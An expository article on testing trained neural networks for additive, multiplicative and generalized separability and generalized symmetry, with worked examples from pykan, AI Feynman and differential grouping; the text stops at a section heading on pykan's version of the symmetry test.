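# Decomposing learned functions into trees of separable and symmetric parts

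## What the tree represents and which functions it can describe

Decomposing a learned function into a tree is a way of finding out how a trained model combines its inputs. The learned function is the input-output mapping that the model computes, considered apart from the internal weights that produce it. The tree has one leaf for each input, and a node wherever a group of inputs enters the function only through a single number. Take the function

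f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = sin(x₁) / √(x₂² + x₃²).

Here x₂ and x₃ are combined first, at a node whose value is r = √(x₂² + x₃²), the distance of the point (x₂, x₃) from the origin. The leaf for x₁ connects directly to the root, where a function of x₁ (the sine) is multiplied by a function of r (the reciprocal). The tree records this grouping and the product at the root, but not that the function of x₁ is a sine.

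A group such as {x₂, x₃}, together with the scalar function through which it acts, is a module. The scalar is not unique. One could label the node with x₂² + x₃² or its logarithm instead of r, because the next function up the tree can undo the change. Every such relabelling preserves the sets of points that share a scalar value, which here are circles around the origin.

Training a network on a table of numbers doesn't produce a formula to inspect. In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) fitted their data with a network of six hidden layers, three of 128 neurons and three of 64. With three inputs, such a network has roughly 50,000 weights, and no single weight corresponds to the fact that x₂ and x₃ affect the output only through r. The tree shows which inputs combine before the others come in, and how the results are joined.

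The tree can be worth having even when nobody can find the formula. *Interprebility 5*, a tutorial for pykan (the software package whose tree converter draws these trees), presents an explicit formula as the ideal and modular structure as an acceptable fallback when the formula is too hard to find. A search for a formula succeeds only if the formula's components are among those it can use. If x₂ and x₃ acted jointly through an irregular empirical curve with no name or short expression, the tree would still have the same shape, and a function of three variables would still reduce to two functions of two variables each, which a person can draw as contour maps.

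### Slopes, the gradient and the Hessian

Partial derivatives and the gradient make this kind of structure testable. The slope of a one-variable function is the rate at which its output changes as its input changes. A function f of several variables has one slope per input, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which f changes as xᵢ changes and the other inputs stay fixed. The gradient is the vector of these partial derivatives. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction.

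In the example, r = 5 when (x₂, x₃) = (3, 4). With x₁ at π/2, where the sine is 1, the slopes along x₂ and x₃ are −0.024 and −0.032. With x₁ at π/6, where the sine is one half, they are −0.012 and −0.016. Both slopes halve, but their ratio stays 3 to 4. Changing x₁ multiplies both slopes by the same factor, which may be negative, so this part of the gradient always lies along the same line.

The Hessian is a square table with a row and a column for every input. Its entry for inputs i and j is the rate at which the slope along xᵢ changes as xⱼ changes. The diagonal entries measure curvature along each input, and the off-diagonal entries measure interaction between pairs of inputs. For x₁·x₂, the slope along x₁ is x₂, so the entry for the pair is 1 everywhere. For x₁² + x₂², the slope along x₁ is 2x₁, which doesn't depend on x₂, so the entry is 0. A zero at one point doesn't rule out interaction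 elsewhere. For example, the entry for x₁²·x₂² is zero at the origin but nonzero wherever both inputs are nonzero. The properties below therefore require zeros throughout the region of interest.

### Multilayer perceptrons and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the standard neural network, made of computing units called neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and constants. With enough neurons, an MLP can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy, so it can stand in for an unknown equation. But an MLP is hard to interpret because a neuron in the first layer typically mixes all the inputs, so x₁ is combined with x₂ and x₃ after one step, even if the learned function as a whole keeps them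 separate.

*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different design, intended to be easier to interpret. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection has its own learnable one-variable function, and the nodes only add their inputs. After training, a user can plot the function on each connection. The name comes from the Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem, by which any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region is a composition of one-variable functions and addition. These one-variable functions need not be smooth, so the theorem long seemed useless for learning. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Ziming Liu and his adviser Max Tegmark came to disagree because a network could approximate the rough functions with smooth ones, and most functions in science are smooth anyway.

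Products were awkward in the original KAN. An addition-only network can multiply, for instance through the identity

x₁·x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²],

and according to *Interpretability 1*, another pykan tutorial, trained KANs usually do arrive at solutions built from linear and quadratic functions. Anyone reading the diagram then has to recognise one product in several parabolas. The tutorial calls the missing multiplication the biggest limitation of the first design, and in 2024 the developers of pykan added nodes that multiply their inputs. This helps a person who reads the network's own diagram. It matters less for the tree, because x₁·x₂ is the same function however a network builds it, and the tests behind the tree use only the function's values and derivatives. An MLP and a KAN that fit the same data well, in their derivatives as well as their values, should therefore give the same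 tree.

### Separability: sums, products and rescaled sums

A function is additively separable if it is a sum of functions of non-overlapping groups of variables, f = g + h. For example, x₁² + x₂·x₃ splits into the groups {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the output, whatever the values of x₂ and x₃. The variables x₂ and x₃ interact with each other, but the Hessian entries that link x₁ to either of them are zero everywhere. A function can also split into more than two groups. One of the examples in *Interprebility 5*, x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄ + x₅·x₆, has three.

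Multiplicative separability replaces the sum with a product, f = g·h, again with no variable in common. The opening example has this property, with g = sin(x₁) and h = 1/r. Moving x₁ now changes the output by a fixed factor instead of a fixed amount. Going from π/6 to π/2 doubles f at every point (x₂, x₃). Logarithms connect the two properties, since wherever f is non-zero

log|f| = log|g| + log|h|,

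and a test that finds sums will therefore find products as well, once it works on log|f|.

Generalized separability covers many functions that are close to being sums or products but are neither. It requires that f = F(g + h), where g and h depend on non-overlapping groups of variables and F is a function of one variable. One example is r = √(x₂² + x₃²), where F is the square root. Raising x₂ from 0 to 3 adds 3 to r when x₃ = 0 but only 1 when x₃ = 4, so r is not a sum of separate functions of x₂ and x₃. It is not a product either, because the same change multiplies r by 1.25 when x₃ = 4 but by about 1.03 when x₃ = 12. The change always adds 9 to r², however, so the contributions add on the squared scale, and F converts their sum back to r. The numerical test for generalized separability uses the ratio between a slope in one group and a slope in the other, because F cancels out of it. For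 r, that ratio is x₂/x₃.

*Interprebility 5* notes that the additive and multiplicative versions coincide, so functions of the form F(g·h) don't need a separate definition. Where g and h are positive, g·h is the exponential of log g + log h, and F can absorb the exponential.

### Generalized symmetry

Generalized symmetry is the most permissive of the four properties. A group of variables has it if the group affects f only through one scalar function h, so that f = g(h(group), other variables). The function g can combine h with the other variables in any way.

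A function can have this property without being separable on any scale. For example, let s = x₁ + x₂ and f = s² + s·x₃. The pair {x₁, x₂} is a module because it affects f only through s. But the ratio of the slopes along s and x₃ is (2s + x₃)/s, which is not a function of s times a function of x₃, so no choice of F makes f a rescaled sum of a part that depends on s and a part that depends on x₃. A tree can still show x₁ and x₂ combining before x₃ joins them, but the join at the root can only be described as "some function of two numbers".

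The constant 3-to-4 ratio in the earlier calculation is characteristic of generalized symmetry. Under this symmetry, the gradient with respect to a module's inputs keeps its direction, apart from sign, as the other inputs vary. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) point out in *AI Feynman 2.0* that one can use this condition to establish that a suitable h exists without knowing what h is, and so put off the slow search for h until it is known to exist.

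"Symmetry" here is closer to its meaning in physics, a change that leaves some quantity as it was, than to its everyday mathematical meaning, which often refers to inputs that one can swap. One can rotate (x₂, x₃) about the origin without changing r, or scale x₂ and x₃ by a common factor without changing their ratio. More generally, any movement along a curve of constant h leaves f unchanged. In x₁·x₂/x₃, the pair {x₂, x₃} has generalized symmetry because it acts only through the ratio x₂/x₃, although swapping the two inputs changes the output. Conversely, x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ + x₃·x₁ is unchanged by any reordering of its inputs, but no pair in it forms a module, because the slopes along x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio (x₂ + x₃)/(x₁ + x₃), which changes with x₃.

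### How the four properties nest

Additive separability is the special case of generalized separability in which F is the identity, F(u) = u. A product is also separable in the generalized sense, with F as the exponential, on a region where its factors are non-zero and neither changes sign. This fails for x₁·x₂ on a square around the origin, because the product is zero along both axes. If g and h are continuous and F(g + h) is zero along both axes, then F(g + h) must be zero throughout a neighbourhood of the origin, but x₁·x₂ is non-zero off the axes.

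Generalized separability in turn implies generalized symmetry. If f = F(g + h), then the variables in g affect f only through the value of g, and those in h only through the value of h, so both groups are modules. The implication also holds for products directly, with no logarithm and no worry about zeros, because a factor is already a single number through which its variables act. So

separable ⊂ generalized-separable ⊂ generalized symmetry,

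with the proviso about zeros for products in the first step. Both inclusions are strict. The distance r is generalized-separable without being a sum or a product, and s² + s·x₃ has generalized symmetry without being generalized-separable.

A single variable always acts through one number, itself, and the full set of inputs always acts through one number, f. Generalized symmetry is therefore informative only for groups of at least two variables that leave at least one out, so a function needs at least three inputs for the property to be informative. This is why r, taken alone, has no non-trivial module, although how x₂ and x₃ combine inside it is still worth labelling. Generalized separability is already a real restriction for functions of two inputs.

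The broadest property determines which variables the tree groups together, and the narrower ones describe how the parts combine. In the opening example, generalized symmetry groups x₂ and x₃ under one node, multiplicative separability describes the root, and generalized separability describes how x₂ and x₃ combine in the factor 1/r.

### Functions with no useful tree

Any formula can also be drawn as an expression graph, whose nodes are basic operations such as addition, multiplication or the sine, as Udrescu and colleagues illustrate. In that graph, a variable gets a new leaf each time the formula mentions it. A tree of modules gives each input only one leaf, which is far more restrictive. The function x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ + x₃·x₁ has an expression graph, but its tree of modules is a single node with three leaves, which shows only that all three inputs interact and no two of them combine first.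 A repeated variable is not always an obstacle, because the tree depends on the function rather than on how it is written. For example, x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₃ mentions x₁ twice, but it equals x₁·(x₂ + x₃), so it has a tree in which x₂ and x₃ combine first.

Whether a function is separable also depends on the choice of inputs. The function sin(x₁) + x₂³ is additively separable. If a data set recorded a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ instead, the same quantity would be sin((a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2)³, which is not a sum of a function of a and a function of b. A flat tree therefore means that the function has no modular structure in the given inputs, though it might have some in other coordinates. Working with the given inputs suits physics, where the measured quantities (a mass, a velocity, a charge) tend to be the ones that formulas group together.

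### Origins of the method

The method grew out of symbolic regression, the search for an explicit formula that fits given data. Udrescu and Tegmark released AI Feynman in 2019 and published it in *Science Advances* in April 2020. Their program recovered all 100 equations they took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while earlier publicly available software recovered 71. It trained a network on the data, then tested the network for additive and multiplicative separability and for pairs of inputs that act only through their difference, sum, product or ratio, a list that leaves out the distance r. Later in 2020, Udrescu and colleagues replaced this list with the general gradient condition, which allows any h and groups of any size, but they tested for generalized separability (which they called "generalized additivity") only in functions of two variables. Both programs broke functions apart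 as a step towards a formula. The tree converter, which the developers of pykan introduced in August 2024, extends generalized separability to larger groups and treats the tree as the final result, whether it starts from a formula, a KAN or another network.

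## Testing whether groups of inputs add or multiply

The Hessian gives a numerical test for sums. Let A and B be two non-overlapping groups that together contain every input, and suppose that f = g(A) + h(B). The slope of f along an input xᵢ in A is the slope of g alone, because h doesn't contain xᵢ. It depends only on the inputs in A, so it stays the same when an input xⱼ in B changes:

∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = 0 for every xᵢ in A and every xⱼ in B.

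The converse holds on any box-shaped region, where A and B can vary independently. If every entry that links A to B is zero throughout the box, the slopes along A's inputs are the same whatever the values in B. Moving A from a reference value a₀ to a new value a then changes f by the same amount at b as at a reference value b₀, which means that

f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀).

The first term on the right depends only on A and the other two only on B, so f is a sum of the required kind.

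In a table whose rows and columns follow the original order of the inputs, the zeros can be hard to spot. For f = x₁·x₃ + x₂·x₄, the Hessian looks scattered until one puts x₃ next to x₁:

```
      x1 x2 x3 x4            x1 x3 x2 x4
x1     0  0  1  0      x1     0  1  0  0
x2     0  0  0  1      x3     1  0  0  0
x3     1  0  0  0      x2     0  0  0  1
x4     0  1  0  0      x4     0  0  1  0
```

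After reordering, the non-zero entries sit in square blocks along the diagonal, one for each group.

Two inputs can have a zero entry in the table and still belong to the same group. *A Recursive Decomposition Method for Large Scale Continuous Optimization* (Sun, Kirley and Halgamuge, 2018) gives the example x₁² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₄)². The entry for x₂ and x₄ is zero, but both inputs interact with x₃, so any sum must keep them in the same group. To find the groups, one can draw a line between every two inputs with a non-zero entry and put inputs together if the lines connect them, directly or through other inputs. In this example, the groups are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}.

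### Products

Products become sums in log|f|, so *KAN 2.0* (2024), the paper that introduced the tree converter, looks for the same blocks in the Hessian of log|f|. Writing fᵢ for the slope along xᵢ and fᵢⱼ for the ordinary Hessian entry, the new entry is

∂²log|f|/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = (f·fᵢⱼ − fᵢ·fⱼ) / f².

Two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ separate multiplicatively when f·fᵢⱼ = fᵢ·fⱼ, where subscripts denote partial derivatives. For f = x₁·x₂, both sides equal x₁·x₂, so the inputs separate, even though their ordinary Hessian entry is 1.

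The absolute value allows for negative outputs, but the logarithm still diverges where f is zero. Near a zero, dividing by f² also magnifies any error in the learned function. A product plus a constant fails the test unless one removes the constant first, and pykan's optional "bias" argument shifts the output before the logarithm is taken.

### How pykan finds the groups

On a trained network, no Hessian entry is exactly zero, and the entries differ from point to point. The pykan package therefore has to combine many Hessians into one table and apply a rule for which entries count as zero. Its function `detect_separability` takes the learned function f and a sample of input points. It first computes the Hessian at every point, using f to test for sums and log|f| to test for products.

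It then multiplies the entry for xᵢ and xⱼ by the standard deviations of both inputs over the sample, so that the result doesn't depend on the inputs' units. For example, recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes the slopes along it a thousand times smaller and its standard deviation a thousand times larger, so the changes cancel. The scaled entry is in the units of the output and roughly measures how much a typical change in xⱼ alters the effect of a typical change in xᵢ.

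For each pair of inputs, pykan next takes the median of the absolute values over all the points to get a single table of scores. Absolute values are necessary because an interaction can be positive in one place and negative in another. For example, the entry for x₁²·x₂² is 4x₁x₂, which averages to zero on a square centered on the origin.

The reason to use a median rather than a mean is clearest with products. If one factor of f is x₁ + x₂, the log-Hessian entry for that pair is −1/(x₁ + x₂)², which grows in size without limit as the sum approaches zero. With both inputs uniform on [−1, 1], the entry's average size is infinite, but its median size is about 2.9, or 0.97 after scaling. However, the median gives a score of zero to any interaction present at fewer than half of the sample points. If f is x₁·x₂ where both inputs are positive and zero everywhere else, the interaction is present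 at only a quarter of the points in a sample spread evenly around the origin, so pykan would miss it. Sun and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which two inputs interact if the entry is non-zero at even one point.

To turn the scores into groups, pykan first assigns a distance of 1 to two inputs whose score is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. It then uses a standard clustering algorithm, which starts with every input in its own cluster and keeps merging the closest clusters until a chosen number remain. pykan runs this algorithm for every possible number of clusters, from one up to the number of inputs. For each result, it computes a residual, which is the sum of the scores for pairs of inputs in different clusters divided by the sum of all the scores. A grouping is acceptable if its residual is small enough, and pykan returns the acceptable grouping with the most clusters. Putting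 all the inputs in one cluster leaves no residual, so if no finer grouping is acceptable, pykan returns that single cluster and treats the function as not separable. MetaBox's *src.environment.problem.SOO.COCO_BBOB.kan.hypothesis*, a documentation page for a copy of this code, gives 0.01 as the default threshold for both the score and the residual.

### The documented example

*Interprebility 5* runs the procedure on x₀·x₁ + x₂·x₃ + x₄·x₅ with 100 random points between −1 and 1. The scores are 0.3147 for the pair {x₀, x₁}, 0.3619 for {x₂, x₃} and 0.3358 for {x₄, x₅}. Every other entry in the score table is zero. The diagonal entries are zero because the function is linear in each input.

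One can predict these numbers. The Hessian entry for x₀ and x₁ is exactly 1 at every point, so the median is 1 and the score is just the product of the two standard deviations. An input spread uniformly over [−1, 1] has mean 0 and variance

½ ∫₋₁¹ x² dx = 1/3.

Each standard deviation is therefore 1/√3, and the product of two of them is 1/3. The reported scores differ from 0.333 because a sample of 100 points has a slightly different spread from the full distribution. For samples of this size, the product should typically differ by about 0.02, and the three scores differ by 0.019, 0.029 and 0.002.

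Here pykan chooses three groups because that is the finest grouping that leaves no more than 1 per cent of the total score outside the clusters. The total is about 2.02, counting each score twice because the table is symmetric. Three clusters, one for each pair, leave nothing outside, as would one or two. A fourth cluster would split a pair, and even the weakest pair accounts for 31 per cent of the total.

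### Testing a grouping that someone proposes

A researcher who already suspects a particular structure can skip the clustering. The function `test_separability` takes a list of groups and returns true only if every score between inputs in different groups is below 0.01. If the list leaves out some inputs, the scores between listed and unlisted inputs must also be below 0.01. In the tutorial, the product (x₀ + x₁)·(x₂ + x₃)·(x₄ + x₅) passes with the groups {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and fails with {0, 1}, {2, 4}, {3, 5}. Groups that could be split further can also pass, such as {0, 1}, {2, 3, 4, 5}, because the test doesn't check scores between inputs in the same group.

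Finding groups and testing them can give conflicting answers. For example, suppose the function is 100x₁² + 100x₂² + x₁·x₂, with both inputs uniform on [−1, 1]. The scaled scores are about 66.7 for each diagonal entry and 0.33 for the interaction. Because the total includes the diagonal, splitting x₁ from x₂ leaves a residual of only 0.5 per cent, and `detect_separability` reports two groups. `test_separability` rejects them because 0.33 is well above the threshold of 0.01. The split is reasonable for an approximate description but not for an exact formula.

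The opposite conflict can occur with chains such as x₁² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₄)². The clustering measures the distance between two clusters by their least related members. After it merges x₂ and x₃, their cluster is at distance 1 from x₄, because x₂ and x₄ have a score of zero. The cluster is also at distance 1 from the unrelated input x₁, so the next merge depends on how the software breaks ties. If it merges x₁ with the pair, the residual is large and pykan finds no split, although the proposed groups {x₁} and {x₂, x₃, x₄} would pass the residual check. The check makes a missed split more likely than a false one, and testing the proposed groups directly can find a split that the clustering missed in a suspected chain.

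### Predicting the fourth corner of a rectangle

The identity at the start of this section also gives a test that needs no derivatives. The points (a₀, b₀), (a, b₀), (a₀, b) and (a, b) are the corners of a rectangle, with group A changing along one side and group B along the other. If f is a sum, three corners determine the fourth:

f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀).

If f is a product, they determine it through multiplication and division:

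f(a, b) = f(a, b₀)·f(a₀, b) / f(a₀, b₀).

The test compares this prediction with the actual value. When each group is a single input and f is smooth, the error of the additive prediction equals the integral of the Hessian entry over the rectangle. Both tests therefore measure the same interaction, but the Hessian test measures it at points and this one sums it over an area. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in that sum. For example, x₁²·x₂² equals 1 at all four corners (±1, ±1), so the prediction is perfect although the inputs interact. Testing many rectangles of different sizes guards against this. If the prediction is right for every (a, b) with one corner held fixed, the function is separable.

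Udrescu and Tegmark trained a network before testing for structure in AI Feynman because a table of data rarely contains all four corners of any rectangle. Their fixed corner has every input at its mean. For each data point, the program computes the error of the prediction relative to the typical size of f. It accepts the split if the root-mean-square error is below ten times the network's validation error (its error on data held back from training). Validation errors in their experiments ranged from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent of the typical output, so the tolerance ranged from about 1 to 0.01 per cent.

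The test needs some tolerance because each corner has its own error. If the errors at four corners were independent and each as large as the validation error, an exactly additive function would still miss by about twice that amount. A factor of ten leaves room for corners where the network is less accurate than usual.

Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025), in *KAN-SR*, a method for finding formulas with KANs, adopted this test with small changes. They also fix one group, then the other, then both at their means, but they compare the prediction with the measured output y and use absolute differences:

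ε_add = ‖y − (f_S + f_R − f₀)‖₁ / ε_val

ε_mult = ‖y − f_S·f_R / f₀‖₁ / ε_val

Here f_S is the network's output with only the inputs in S varying, f_R its output with only the remaining inputs varying, f₀ its output with everything at the mean, and ε_val the validation error. The function counts as separable if either number is below 10. When several splits pass, the program keeps the one with the smallest error. A false split wastes a lot of computation at this stage, because the program then creates two new data sets from the network's outputs and searches each for a formula. The network's errors become errors in the new data, which is one reason the program first looks for simplifications that don't need such data.

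### Exclusive-or, where derivatives don't exist

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its inputs can't change by a small amount, so it has no slopes or Hessian, but its four possible inputs are the corners of a rectangle. Since f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 1) = 1, f(1, 1) would be 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 if the function were additive. The actual value is 0, so it isn't additive.

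The multiplicative prediction would require dividing by f(0, 0), which is zero. One can avoid the division by comparing the products of opposite corners, which are equal for any multiplicatively separable function. Here f(0, 0)·f(1, 1) = 0 and f(1, 0)·f(0, 1) = 1, so exclusive-or isn't a product either. (It does equal ½ − ½(1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂), a product plus a constant.)

A smooth network trained on the four cases has a Hessian, but its entries depend on how the network fills in the space between the bits. For example, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁²x₂² both reproduce exclusive-or exactly. The off-diagonal Hessian entry is −2 everywhere for the first function and −8x₁x₂ for the second, which runs from 0 at one corner to −8 at the opposite one. The rectangle test gives −2 for both because it uses only the function's values at the four cases, but this requires a reference point that is an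 actual input. AI Feynman and KAN-SR use the mean, which is one half for a balanced bit, so their results would again depend on the network's values between the bits.

### The same idea in black-box optimization

Researchers in optimization had been using rectangle tests to help minimise functions of hundreds or thousands of variables that they could evaluate but not differentiate, such as the output of an engineering simulation. If such a function is a sum of parts with no variables in common, one can minimise each part separately, which is far easier. Differential grouping, the best-known way to find the parts, changes one variable and records the change in the output, then repeats this with a second variable set to a different value. If the two changes in the output differ, the variables interact.

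*A Fast Differential Grouping Algorithm for Large Scale Black-Box Optimization* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves the corresponding result for whole groups, that a group separates from all the remaining variables if and only if every rectangle between them satisfies the additive identity. When two groups leave out some variables, the identity is necessary but not sufficient for them to separate, because a variable outside both can link them, as in the chain above. The original differential grouping did not detect such indirect links, so it performed poorly on some benchmark functions.

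Later versions checked every pair of variables and then grouped the variables connected by interactions. Even when values are reused, this takes (n² + n + 2)/2 evaluations for n variables: one at a base point, one for each variable changed alone, and one for each pair changed together. Sun and colleagues' recursive differential grouping needs fewer than 6n·log₂(n) evaluations. It first tests one variable against all the others at once. If that variable interacts with none of them, it needs no further tests. Otherwise, the method splits the others into two halves, tests the variable against each half, and continues only with the halves that interact with it.

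When one rectangle tests many variables, their effects can cancel. In x₁·(x₂ − x₃), raising x₂ and x₃ by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged, so a rectangle that moves them together reveals no interaction with x₁. Like pykan, most of these methods also need a threshold. Ren and colleagues report that the results of several earlier versions are very sensitive to it, and their own algorithm sets it from the distribution of the interaction scores. With an exact simulation, the errors are mainly rounding errors, which can be bounded. A learned function also has fitting errors, which are usually much larger and vary across the input space, so thresholds from optimization don't carry over directly to networks.

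### Measuring how far a function is from a sum

Statisticians have generally measured how much of a function's variation comes from interactions, rather than testing whether the interactions vanish. Their main tool is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition, which writes f as a constant, plus a function of each input, plus a function of each pair, and so on. Each term contains only what the simpler terms leave unexplained. If the inputs are independent, the variance of f is the sum of the terms' variances, so each term accounts for a definite share. In pykan's six-input example, each of the three products accounts for a third of the variance, and the single-input terms account for none.

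Giles Hooker applied this idea to learned functions in *Discovering Additive Structure in Black Box Functions* (2004). His score for an interaction is the accuracy lost when the function is replaced with the closest sum that leaves the interaction out. This score and a Hessian test can disagree, as they do for x₁ + x₂ + 0.1·x₁·x₂ with both inputs uniform on [−1, 1]. The interaction accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variance, so a sum is an excellent approximation. But pykan's score for the pair is 0.033, which is above its threshold, so it doesn't split them. Hooker's score is better for judging whether a few one-variable plots would describe the model well, but the small product matters when recovering an exact formula.

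*ORACLE* (2025) takes a related approach, fitting tables of single-input effects and pairwise interactions to a trained network's outputs on a grid. The tables are easy to plot and compare, but they omit interactions among three or more inputs. For x₁·x₂·x₃ with inputs spread symmetrically around zero, every single-input and pairwise term in the ANOVA decomposition is zero, and the whole function is a three-way interaction. The Hessian test still detects the dependence. Its entry for x₁ and x₂ is x₃, whose typical size is one half, so all three inputs end up in one group.

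One can also test for an interaction while fitting the data. *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, by Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, compares an unrestricted model with one that can't represent the interaction. If the restricted model predicts about as well, the interaction is probably unnecessary. Because the test compares predictions, an artefact in one network's curvature doesn't affect the result, but each new hypothesis requires a new restricted model.

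### Cost and choice of test

The rectangle test in AI Feynman tries every way of dividing the inputs into two groups. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such divisions, so each additional input roughly doubles the work. The other methods grow much more slowly:

| Method | What it has to compute | 6 inputs | 20 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle test on every split | splits to test, each over the whole data set | 31 | 524,287 | about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ |
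| Hessian block test | entries at each sample point | 36 | 400 | 1,000,000 |
| Rectangle test on every pair | function values for one base point | 22 | 211 | 500,501 |
| Recursive differential grouping | function values, upper limit | 94 | 519 | 59,795 |

Trying every split is practical for formulas from physics textbooks. The equations that Udrescu and Tegmark used have at most nine inputs, so there are at most 255 splits. The recursive method is designed for much larger problems. The maximum work it is guaranteed to need is less than the work of checking every pair only when there are more than about 70 inputs.

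For a smooth network with up to a few hundred inputs, the Hessian test is usually more convenient, because one table of scores covers every possible grouping. It also evaluates the network only at the sample points, whereas a rectangle can have corners far from any data if the inputs are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal throughout a data set, a point with x₁ at its maximum and x₂ at its mean is unlike any training point. This problem didn't arise in AI Feynman's benchmark, where the inputs were sampled independently, mostly between 1 and 5.

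The Hessian test needs meaningful second derivatives. Many MLPs use the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists, even if the network has learned x₁·x₂ almost perfectly. Udrescu and Tegmark used softplus, a smooth version of the rectified linear unit. Even in smooth networks, training fits only the function's values, and small ripples that barely affect the output can have large curvature. Rectangles with long sides are less sensitive to ripples, because small errors at the corners cause only a small error in the result. They are the natural choice for piecewise linear networks, discrete inputs and programs that return only values. With more than about 20 inputs, one would apply them to pairs or use the recursive method, then check the resulting groups against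 all the remaining inputs on fresh rectangles.

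## Testing whether inputs act through one combined quantity

In f = (x₁ + x₂)·x₃, the inputs x₁ and x₂ matter only through their sum. The slopes of f reveal this even to someone who has no idea that the combined quantity is a sum. Suppose that a group of inputs x′ has generalized symmetry, so that f = g(h(x′), x″), where x″ stands for all the other inputs. By the chain rule, the slope along an input xᵢ in the group is

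∂f/∂xᵢ = g₁ · ∂h/∂xᵢ,

where g₁ is the slope of g along its first argument. Every input in the group has the same factor g₁. This factor can depend on x″, but the slopes of h can't. Changing x″ can therefore lengthen, shorten or reverse the group's part of the gradient, but it can't turn it. If one divides this part by its length, the resulting unit gradient depends only on x′, apart from its sign.

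Conversely, if the direction never depends on x″, then under mild conditions f depends on x′ only through a single quantity h(x′). A usable h is the learned function itself with the other inputs frozen at a reference value c, so h(x′) = f(x′, c). Any curve along which h is constant runs at right angles to the gradient of h. For any other value of x″, the gradient of f over the group lies along the same line, so f is also constant along that curve. The argument requires that the gradient of h isn't zero and that the points sharing a value of h form a single connected piece.

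The slopes of (x₁ + x₂)·x₃ with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are x₃, x₃ and x₁ + x₂. The gradient over the group {x₁, x₂} is (x₃, x₃), which always lies along the diagonal, so the group passes the test. For example, the gradient is (2, 2) when x₃ = 2 and (−1, −1) when x₃ = −1.

Over the group {x₁, x₃}, the gradient is (x₃, x₁ + x₂), and the outside input is x₂. At x₁ = x₃ = 1, the gradient is (1, 1) when x₂ = 0 and (1, 2) when x₂ = 1. Its angle to the x₁ axis changes from 45 to 63 degrees, so the group fails the test. A small increase in x₁ is offset by an equal decrease in x₃ when x₂ = 0, but by half that decrease when x₂ = 1. If x₁ and x₃ acted through one number, this ratio would not depend on x₂.

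The condition also covers combinations that a hand-written list would be unlikely to include. Udrescu and colleagues' test equations include the relativistic formula for adding four velocities, in which v₁ and v₂ enter only through (v₁ + v₂)/(1 + v₁v₂) when the speed of light is 1. The ratio of the slopes along v₁ and v₂ is (1 − v₂²)/(1 − v₁²), whatever the other two velocities are.

### Measuring how much the direction varies

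On a trained network, the direction is never exactly constant. Udrescu and colleagues therefore measure its spread. For a given data point, their program keeps the group's values x′ and combines them with the values of x″ from m other data points. It computes the unit gradient over the group, v̂ⱼ, at each of these m combinations, and then calculates

V = 1 − max (1/m) Σⱼ (μ·v̂ⱼ)²,

where the maximum is over all unit vectors μ. The best μ is the direction that lines up most closely with the gradients, and V is the average share of their squared length that lies off that direction.

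The product μ·v̂ⱼ is squared because g₁ can be negative, which reverses the unit gradient. For example, if x₃ is positive at half the points and negative at the other half, the unit gradients of (x₁ + x₂)·x₃ over {x₁, x₂} point in two opposite directions. They average to zero even though they all lie on one line. The square (μ·v̂ⱼ)² is the same for v̂ⱼ and −v̂ⱼ, so reversals don't affect V.

There is no need to search for the best μ. The sum equals μᵀMμ, where

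M = (1/m) Σⱼ v̂ⱼv̂ⱼᵀ

is a table with one row and one column for each of the k inputs in the group. The largest value of μᵀMμ is the largest eigenvalue of M, the factor by which M stretches the direction it stretches most. So V is one minus the largest eigenvalue. Udrescu and colleagues write "smallest" in their text, but that contradicts their own equation. When all the gradients lie on one line, M has one eigenvalue equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and one minus the smallest would give 1 for a perfect symmetry instead of 0.

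They also give the upper limit of V as 1 − 1/m, but the limit depends on the group size k, not on the number of sampled points. The k eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1, because each v̂ⱼ has length 1. The largest is therefore at least 1/k, so V is at most 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for a pair and about 0.67 for three inputs.

In the example, take x₁ = x₃ = 1 and let x₂ be −1, 0 and 1. For the group {x₁, x₃}, the gradients are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). Scaling them to unit length and averaging the products gives

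```
M = | 0.57  0.30 |
    | 0.30  0.43 |
```

with eigenvalues 0.81 and 0.19, so V = 0.19. For {x₁, x₂}, every entry of M is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and V = 0. For a pair of inputs whose gradients differ only slightly in direction, V is approximately the variance of their angle in radians. A value of 0.01 thus corresponds to a typical spread of about 6 degrees.

The program computes V at the data points for every group of up to three inputs and picks the group with the smallest median V as its best candidate. This slightly favours pairs, because random directions give a V of about 0.5 for a pair and 0.67 for three inputs. Some group will also have the smallest median even if the function contains no modules, so the program needs a further check once it has a candidate for h. The program moves from a data point to another point with the same h and records how much f changes. For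 a true module, the change should be close to zero.

### The version in pykan

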